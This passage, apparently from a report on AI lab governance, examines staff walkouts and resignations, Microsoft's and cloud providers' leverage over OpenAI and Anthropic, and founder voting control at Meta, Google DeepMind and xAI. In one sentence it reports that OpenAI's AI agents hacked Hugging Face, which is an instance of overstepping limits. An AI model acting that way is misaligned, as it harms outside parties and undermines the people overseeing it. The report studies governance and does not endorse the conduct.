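In 2026 OpenAI's employees won a smaller dispute over politics. Brockman had pledged $50 million to a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums in US elections) that opposed regulation and oversight of AI. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) identifies the network Brockman supported as Leading the Future, which had announced more than $100 million in backing.

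*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from internal Slack messages. On June 1, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a company blog post on AI policy and politics. Staff objected both to the company's wording and to how Brockman was spending his own money, and he decided not to pay the second half of his pledge, $25 million. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Arabic account of the leaked messages, attributes the retreat to fear of losing talent to Anthropic.

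That explanation is consistent with staff having a credible threat to leave. OpenAI's researchers could move to a competitor with a reputation for favoring regulation, and the company gave up no product or revenue by conceding. Brockman withheld $25 million from Leading the Future. By July, seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to oppose his network. The withheld payment was over a hundred times as large, so internal pressure apparently changed the balance of campaign money far more than the employees' donations did.

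The win was limited, because Brockman had already paid the first half and the network had other backers. He also seems to have kept his full authority inside the company. In August he called Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending after eight months in the job, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

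A much longer list of signatures that summer put no comparable pressure on anyone. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories did not threaten to stop work. They included Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so staff were not opposing management.

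A small group of employees can be vulnerable to dismissal. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", while they accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Two of them had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI defended itself in an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

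Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a press leak and appealed to OpenAI's internal safety bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that if conduct that was normal a month earlier now led to dismissal, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is". They have an obvious interest in this account, but if they are right, the fear makes collective action harder, because a coalition needs someone to speak first.

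### Resigning one at a time

Most employees who object to a lab's direction leave alone or in small groups. In the invented model, one resignation from a staff of 770 reduces the value of staying by about $1,300 for an employee with $1 million in shares, so few colleagues would leave because of it. Someone who has left also can no longer withhold their labor.

Such departures can matter later even if they change little at the time. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. They did not stop OpenAI from commercializing its research, but they created a rival that could hire its dissenters. Six years later, the prospect of losing staff to Anthropic apparently helped to change Brockman's mind.

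The 2024 departures are harder to interpret. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May, six months after the near-unanimous letter. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, contrasts the turmoil with the staff's earlier unity. John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped launch ChatGPT, followed in August, and Fortune (2024) reported that Brockman was taking a sabbatical at the same time. In September, Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and vice president Barret Zoph announced on the same day that they were leaving (Fortune, 2024). Murati's spokesperson denied that burnout or management struggles had influenced her. Not all of these departures were protests, the people leaving made no joint demand, and Altman stayed in charge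 throughout.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right about the danger and that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, but he stayed at the company.

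David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson and Coxon drew attention to the risks, but their departures could not force a lab to act.

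Former employees can still help people who hold formal power. According to Fortune, about a year after the 2024 departures, former OpenAI employees asked California's attorney general to intervene in the company's restructuring, and a group of them filed a court brief accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Joe Benton took a different route and moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, which independently evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging.

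### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) argues that staff who put safety first should quit. Bengio, whose research helped found modern deep learning, addresses people he trained and people who learned from his work. He argues partly from his own experience, saying that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved, and told himself that others would fix any catastrophic risk in time. Lab staff face the same temptation, and owning shares in the company gives them a financial reason to stay as well.

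Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit in 2026, describes a subtler version. If you believe your lab is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he recalls that any decision that risked falling behind seemed to need a strong justification. He also says that few people leave Anthropic, which may mean that few employees see this reasoning from outside.

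The case for staying is that some work can only be done inside the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he decided to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Somebody will do that job, and it plausibly matters who. Korbak and colleagues point out that safety staff also see risks before anyone else. Outsiders can't raise an alarm about a test they never hear of. If everyone who would object to a dangerous release resigns beforehand, management will face fewer objections.

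Both sides have a point, but they often argue about individuals, when leverage comes mostly from acting together. Employees who leave separately give up a threat they might have made as a group, and those who would never leave have no threat to make. Employees are in a stronger position if they stay and credibly agree to leave together under stated conditions, such as the release of a model that failed a specified test. Such an agreement is difficult to organize in secret and risky to organize openly, especially after the October firings.

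By November 2026, many employees had a motive to put pressure on their companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

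These accounts are anonymous, so we can't tell from them how many employees would act. Staff are also likely to be less united than in 2023. Altman's supporters had one demand, and the board could grant it in a day. The people in Mills's report disagree about the remedy. Some think the problem is fixable, others want to stop training new models entirely, and some would keep the strongest models for internal use. Staff also now have a financial reason not to act. In 2023, signing the letter protected the tender offer, whereas forcing a lab to withhold its best product would probably reduce the value of the staff's own shares, and Anthropic's employees hold shares too.

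### Hiring the people and leaving the company

A rival can hire most of a lab's researchers at once without buying the lab. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the AI developer Inflection, and most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection's investors got money back and still owned the company, but it had lost most of the people who made it valuable.

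Something similar happened at Windsurf, an AI coding company, in July 2025. After OpenAI's deal to buy it for about $3 billion lapsed, Google paid about $2.4 billion for a license and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, and a small group of researchers. Most employees did not get an offer from Google and spent a weekend at a company without its founders, until the AI firm Cognition bought what was left. An offer to a whole staff unites it, as Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's employees did in 2023, but Google's selective offer divided Windsurf's staff by giving a few people an excellent outside option and leaving the rest with a damaged employer.

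Murati led Thinking Machines, the lab she founded after leaving OpenAI, but could not stop staff from leaving, even though no license deal was involved. In January 2026, OpenAI rehired Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz and her co-founder Zoph, who had resigned from OpenAI on the same day as she did.

In all three cases the formal owners kept everything the law lets them own. Their veto over a sale gave them much less power than it seems to, because the buyer could get most of what it wanted by making job offers. An oversight body with the power to block a merger should expect the same problem. It would need some authority over licenses and mass hiring deals, and even then it couldn't stop employees from resigning.

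### Does automating research weaken staff?

Staff power depends on how much a lab needs its employees' work, and AI now does a growing share of that work. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Infobae reported from the company's October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. The code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

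Suppose, in the invented model, that AI systems could preserve half of a lab's value even if the entire staff left, so that staying pays *s*(1 − *p*/2). With the strong outside offer of $0.8 million, leaving becomes better only once 40 percent of colleagues go, compared with 20 percent without automation. With the weak offer of $0.2 million, nobody gains by leaving, even if everyone else leaves. Automation therefore makes a run harder to start and less harmful if it happens.

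Anthropic's figures don't show that it has reached that point. They measure who does the work, but bargaining power depends on who could take over if someone refused to do it. An engineer who directs AI systems producing 45 times as much code may be easier to replace, because a colleague could instruct the same systems, or harder to replace if few others can tell when the systems' output is wrong. The most likely result is that a few employees gain leverage and most lose it.

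Whether management or the board benefits depends on who can direct the AI systems. If management controls them, it can release a model over the objections of most of its researchers. A board that dismissed its chief executive could also withstand a staff walkout more easily than OpenAI's board could have in 2023, but only if it had secured computing power and kept a few people able and willing to run the models.

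## What power do investors and compute providers have without board seats?

In November 2023, OpenAI trained and ran its models on computers owned by Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft had no vote on who led OpenAI, but its contracts gave it rights to most of what OpenAI's staff worked with, so it could offer those staff another place to continue their work.

### What Microsoft got for $13 billion

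Microsoft invested in OpenAI in three rounds. The fullest account of the terms is in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which deleted many confidential passages before publication. The deletions include the size of the 2021 investment, which Quartz puts at $2 billion in a report on *Musk v. Altman*.

| Deal | Investment | What changed |
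|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and alone could commercialize new technology from the partnership. It could appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit. |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | OpenAI gained some right to commercialize the technology itself. Microsoft kept its right to appoint a director. |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Microsoft had to build a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI had to buy them. The agreement ran for about eight years and gave Microsoft no right to appoint a director. |

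Microsoft never used its right to appoint a director to OpenAI's board. Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, but he left OpenAI's in March 2023, eight months before the firing.

Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could use and sell it too. The license excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. OpenAI had to host all its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Piedmont Exedra reported from Nadella's cross-examination that Microsoft could also take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercialization of the technology, and could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, a number due to rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees.

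Microsoft earned money from OpenAI's payments for Azure, a share of profits and its equity. A Microsoft executive testified that total revenue from the relationship had reached about $9.5 billion. The investment agreements set a generous cap on Microsoft's returns. In a January 2023 memo reported by GeekWire, Brad Smith projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times Microsoft's $13 billion investment. A footnote described a 20 percent annual increase from 2025, which would double the $92 billion within four years.

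### Money that comes back as cloud spending

Microsoft had delivered only a fraction of its $13 billion investment in OpenAI when the board fired Sam Altman, according to a report relayed by Kahn (2023) in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 and was hiring fast, so it probably could not have gone long without the next installment.

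OpenAI also had to spend much of Microsoft's investment with Microsoft. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), calls this pattern "circular spending". The staff obtained internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to press reports that the staff compiled, Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud after Amazon's first $4 billion investment. It promised Google at least $3 billion, more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested. OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft appears only as "billions", so outsiders can't calculate how much of Microsoft's $13 billion investment was in effect computing.

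At least one provider said publicly that its investments and cloud contracts were separate. FTC staff thought internal documents suggested that the two were linked at more than one company.

This arrangement makes the lab more dependent on the investor than an ordinary investment would, because the lab has promised to spend the money on one cloud and has to renegotiate before it can use another supplier. The investor also risks less than the headline amount. One provider wrote internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

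### What Microsoft could and could not do in November 2023

Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal. It could not vote against the decision or block it, and its say in "major decisions" evidently did not cover the choice of chief executive. Over the following days, Microsoft's executives dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI and had very little direct contact with the directors.

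Microsoft could give OpenAI's staff a working substitute for their employer. Besides jobs, which most technology companies could have offered, it had a license to OpenAI's existing technology and owned the machines on which the staff already ran their models. Engineers who moved there would have had far less to rebuild than at another company. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The claim about people was the weakest, since Microsoft was still trying to hire several hundred of them.

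Microsoft could also have threatened to withhold computing and its next payment. OpenAI might have had a good legal case, but as Kahn pointed out, Microsoft could have done great damage before a court heard it. The CMA's published account describes the job offers but mentions no such threat. Microsoft may not have needed to make one, because the directors knew it owned the machines.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but gave as much weight to the executives and staff who organized the petition. It also found that Microsoft's role in choosing the new directors was not decisive, which fits the text thread with Altman. Microsoft needed the staff to keep rivals from soon overtaking the models it licensed, and the staff had no comparable machines without Microsoft.

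### Microsoft needed OpenAI too

In April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing to invest the $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software for its early personal computers, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company. Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams went without scarce computing power. He said Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

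Nadella's email is better evidence of Microsoft's weakness than what he said in court, where he had a strong reason to stress it. He wrote the email two years before Musk sued. It also helps explain why Microsoft supported Altman's return to OpenAI instead of trying to absorb the staff. Microsoft had a license to what OpenAI had already made, but it still needed someone to make the next model.

### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's hold

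Microsoft's everyday influence was mainly over OpenAI's business partners. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and it did not go ahead. Redactions in the CMA's decision make it hard to tell whether Microsoft stopped it. But Microsoft seems to have accepted OpenAI's deal with Apple, and it did not stop OpenAI from launching ChatGPT Enterprise, which targeted Microsoft's own corporate customers.

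After the crisis Microsoft obtained a non-voting observer's seat on the nonprofit's board, but gave it up in July 2024. OpenAI then reduced its dependence on Microsoft's money and computing capacity. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity for a right of first refusal. It also allowed OpenAI to build capacity elsewhere, mostly for research and training. These changes allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-center venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend $100 billion initially.

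OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's leverage over five critical inputs. Both accounts were convenient for OpenAI. By the time it gave the second, it was planning a restructuring in which Microsoft had a stake, so a regulator worried about Microsoft would have been useful to it.

OpenAI also argued that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA omits the name of this right from its text but describes it as a type of financial investor protection. Microsoft eventually consented, and it did well out of the October 2025 restructuring. It got rights to technology developed after AGI, uncapped returns, and a stake of about 27 percent in the commercial company. Quartz reports that the stake is worth around $135 billion and that OpenAI's valuation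 exceeds $850 billion, but those figures are inconsistent. A 27 percent stake worth $135 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, and at $850 billion the stake would be worth about $230 billion.

Microsoft's contractual hold on OpenAI weakened again in 2026. The two companies made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to offer all its products on any cloud. GeekWire relayed a report that they had also capped OpenAI's revenue-share payments at $38 billion. If OpenAI's board dismissed a chief executive today, Microsoft could still offer OpenAI's staff the use of its license and computing power. OpenAI would have a better chance of continuing without Microsoft, but other cloud providers could also try to hire its staff.

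### Investors who bring only money

Thrive and the other financial investors had much less power in November 2023 because they supplied nothing that OpenAI used every day. Kahn thought they still had some leverage through the employees' pending share sale. An investor loses that kind of leverage once it pays, and regains it only when the lab wants more money.

Investors can keep some leverage by paying in stages and attaching conditions. When SoftBank agreed in spring 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The possible loss of $20 billion gave every party whose consent was needed a reason to reach an agreement. It is uncertain how much difference the condition made, because OpenAI had already announced its plan to restructure in December 2024.

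Anthropic's investors also attach conditions to their funding. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon promised $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reaches certain milestones, InterCapital reports. Amazon's stake can't exceed 12 percent, and Anthropic's filing to go public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic partners. A revenue target may still affect product decisions. If withholding a model would make Anthropic miss the target, management would have to consider the lost funding as well as the lost sales.

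### What the two regulators found

The FTC staff report describes several powers that a provider can have without a vote. One partnership gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. At least one barred the lab from releasing a new model by itself before launching it on the provider's cloud. Providers also saw confidential information about their partners' finances and customers. One provider had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. The staff concealed which company each document came from, so readers usually can't match a term to a lab.

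The staff warned that exclusivity terms and technical obstacles could make it harder for labs to change providers. They did not say whether anyone had broken the law, and their evidence from the companies ended in September 2024.

The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, opened an investigation in December 2023 because of Microsoft's part in Altman's return to OpenAI. British merger law distinguishes material influence over a company's policy from de facto control, which the CMA defines as the ability to determine that policy. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control, so there was no new merger to review. Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019, and the deadline for reviewing that had passed.

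Critics suspected that the CMA was under political pressure to favor economic growth. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who called the decision a "bad sign", and notes that it came a day after the formal merger inquiry opened. The one-day gap is weak evidence of political pressure, since the CMA had already been investigating for fifteen months.

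The CMA judged Microsoft's control over OpenAI as of March 2025. It relied particularly on changes made that January, which had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing. Its decision therefore doesn't settle how much control Microsoft had in November 2023. Also, a company that can't determine a lab's general policy may still be able to prevail in one emergency.

### Anthropic's many suppliers

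Anthropic has avoided relying on a single provider, but it has made large commitments to several. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the amended prospectus of November 2, 2026 lists minimum payments to three clouds totaling $276.2 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) is the source for the SpaceX figure, which is a maximum.

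| Supplier | Commitment | Period | What happens if Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the shortfall, and can cancel only for a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only for Microsoft's breach, or for capacity not yet delivered |
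| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Either side could end an early contract on 90 days' notice |

Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure total $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year of September 30, 2026. That is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue, which was $17.0 billion for the quarter. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can pay for now. But many of its customers can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If the board withdrew Anthropic's best-selling model, the company would lose the revenue quickly and still owe its cloud providers their minimum payments. That could influence the board's decision even if no provider said anything.

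Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they might put their own computing needs first. It has spent years building software that assigns work to different types of chips across several clouds, which makes any one supplier easier to replace. It is also setting up data centers through partners under a program called Anthropic Direct, with lease payments of $125.2 billion. This only partly reduces its dependence on the cloud companies, because Google and Amazon may help finance its infrastructure.

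### Could a provider really cut off a lab?

A provider that cut off a lab would lose the lab's payments, damage any stake it held in the lab and probably face a lawsuit. Other customers might also worry about being cut off. But the provider would get its chips back, and their value depends on the market. In late 2023, according to press reports cited by the FTC staff, AI developers waited months to rent such chips from the big clouds. Microsoft could have found other uses for the machines OpenAI was using almost at once, while OpenAI would have struggled to find replacements. A chip shortage reduces the provider's losses from a cutoff and increases the harm to the lab, while a glut does the opposite.

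Even so, offering to hire OpenAI's staff was a better option for Microsoft in 2023 than cutting off the company's compute. A cutoff would have wrecked a company in which Microsoft had invested billions, and a court might have ordered Microsoft to pay damages. Hiring the staff was lawful, and Microsoft could withdraw the offer as soon as the board gave in.

Anthropic could withstand a cutoff much better. Its third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day. If a provider with a quarter of its capacity shut it out, replacing that capacity took 90 days and sales fell in proportion, Anthropic would lose about $4.1 billion, or roughly 3 percent of its cash and short-term investments. The quarter and the 90 days are invented, and the estimate leaves out customers who would never come back. But sales might hardly fall at first, because Anthropic could move some machines from research to serving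 customers and accept a delay to its next model. By Kahn's figures, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on computing for serving customers.

The large minimum commitments bind both companies. Anthropic can't credibly threaten to leave Amazon, since it would have to pay anyway. If Amazon breached the contract, it would risk $110 billion of future revenue, about 19 percent of its cloud division's order backlog.

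A provider that wants to apply pressure is more likely to deliver late or refuse to supply extra capacity. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. There is no sign that this delay was a tactic, but a lab would struggle to prove it if it were. Anthropic has the right to cancel undelivered capacity, but doing so would only save it money, and it would still lack the chips.

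SpaceX is the supplier most likely to cut Anthropic off. It owns xAI, a direct competitor that could use the machines itself, and the 90-day clause lets it end the early contract without breaching it. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, when the contract was worth $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic has since signed further deals with SpaceX. If it uses all the capacity on offer, its annual payments to SpaceX could approach its average minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, about $34 billion a year. Moving would then cost considerably more than PitchBook estimated, unless the later contracts require longer notice.

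## What happens where a founder or a parent company holds the votes?

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also train frontier models, but none has had a public leadership fight like OpenAI's. At each, one owner has enough votes to settle such a fight before it starts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of DeepMind. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg's voting power as of April 1. SpaceX owns xAI, and *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) describes Elon Musk's position at SpaceX after its June listing.

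| Lab | Who holds the votes | Share of votes | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 100% | 100% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13.5% |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | More than 80% | About 42% |

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind got its best terms before Google bought it. According to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the Economist's magazine 1843, co-founder and chief executive Demis Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the company's sale to Google for $600 million. DeepMind had also held talks with Facebook. Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board and signed a contract with DeepMind called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google's summary of the magazine's findings, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally under the contract, and the ethics board would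 have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

On paper, the board's control over AGI was an extraordinary power for an oversight body. But the account of the contract relies on an unnamed person familiar with the deal, and that control would have begun only once somebody decided AGI existed. The public learned of the board through a leak. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still would not tell The Guardian who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met.

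DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, such as one used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed. The Verge, citing that report, said a separate ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee DeepMind's future work. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

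Hassabis was in a strong bargaining position in 2013 because he could look for another buyer or refuse to sell. After the sale he could only resign. His researchers could resign too, and their loss would have hurt Google badly, but they would have left their code and computers behind and needed another rich backer. Nobody made them a collective offer like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff. The contract was also hard to use as a threat, since DeepMind would have had to enforce it against the company that could replace its directors.

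In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had alarmed Google's management, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. The merger gave Hassabis, who led the combined unit, more staff and computing power, but DeepMind lost much of its separation from the rest of Google. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had given Hassabis his new authority and could revoke it.

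Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Pichai did not appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the unit as a senior vice president under Pichai. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said this moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed that and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, though Google can withdraw that autonomy. Hassabis said he had chosen to step back, and there is no public evidence that Pichai forced him out.

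### What Google's staff won and lost

Google's employees have won concessions from management but have not been able to keep them. In 2018, after a staff revolt over a military contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

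More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider, but they were a tiny part of Google's workforce. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, argued against the deal internally for months and tried to enlist Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He resigned in June. Meanwhile, a group of London employees had begun the first formal attempt to unionize a frontier lab. Nolan reports that, as of August, Google had declined to recognize the union voluntarily and had offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

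A union would make it easier for DeepMind's staff to act together, but it would not give them a veto over military contracts. If a British employer loses a union recognition case, the law normally requires it to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays.

Google's staff had an easier win in 2019, against an ethics council. On March 26, Google's head of global affairs announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight outside experts who would meet four times that year and offer "diverse perspectives" on problems such as facial recognition, but it gave them no power to stop a product.

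One of the eight, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced four days later that he had declined the invitation. Employees launched a petition the next day, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019). They wanted Google to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on LGBTQ people, immigrants and the environment. Nearly 2,500 had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one*, by the time Google abolished the whole council on April 4, nine days after announcing it.

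Google lost little beyond some embarrassment by scrapping the council, because none of its products or contracts waited on the council's approval. Giving up the Pentagon deal would have meant losing a customer and probably some goodwill in Washington. What Google stood to lose seems a better explanation than the petitions' difference in size for why only one of them worked.

### Meta's annual vote

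Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares, which have ten votes each. He had about 66 percent of the votes present at Meta's annual meeting on May 27, based on the company's count of the shares of each class that took part (Meta, 2026). If every other shareholder there had supported a proposal he opposed, it would have received about 34 percent.

One proposal asked Meta to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. Its sponsor, a pension fund, said that 88 percent of outside shareholders had supported the idea in 2025. That figure is hard to check because Meta does not publish results by share class, and the board also opposed a proposal to publish them. At the 2026 meeting, 88 percent support among outside shareholders would have been about 30 percent of the total vote, which looks like a heavy defeat. All the outside investors' proposals failed, according to Barchart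 (2026).

Outside shareholders do not vote as a bloc. The investor memo *Meta SEC Filing* (2026) calculates that a 2025 proposal about antisemitism and other online hate won just over 46 percent of the vote excluding Zuckerberg's shares, so it would have failed even if he had abstained.

Meta's board counts every director except Zuckerberg as independent. These directors can argue with him, but he can replace any of them. Meta also has little need for investors' money, because it made an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025. The founders of Uber and WeWork lost their jobs despite their supervoting shares, but their companies depended on outside funding.

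Meta's outside shareholders can still sell or sue. According to the pension fund, Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 after its AI spending alarmed investors. Zuckerberg's own paper loss was roughly $29 billion, but no one could make him change course. The following month, he and other Meta directors agreed to a $190 million settlement with shareholders who alleged that the board had failed to oversee him on privacy. Such a lawsuit can reveal a failure of oversight, but usually years after the decision.

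### xAI and its missing co-founders

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. As The Decoder explained, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of whether the company was meeting its commitment to society, and a public report. xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported on in August 2025. Musk also sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. xAI did not need any outside body's consent to drop its benefit corporation status.

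Musk then combined xAI with his other companies. xAI bought X, the social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that SpaceX paid entirely in stock and that the deal valued xAI at about $250 billion. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both purchases as transactions between companies under common control, meaning that Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal.

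Musk had 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes before it went public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Selling shares to the public reduced that only slightly. SpaceX's ten-vote shares also elect a majority of the board as a separate class, so as long as Musk holds most of that class, he can choose most of the directors even if his share of all votes falls below half. His control lets SpaceX claim exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules.

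All eleven of Musk's xAI co-founders had left by the end of March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). One of the last two to leave, Manuel Kroiss, had led the team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a gradual exodus. The co-founders made no joint public demand.

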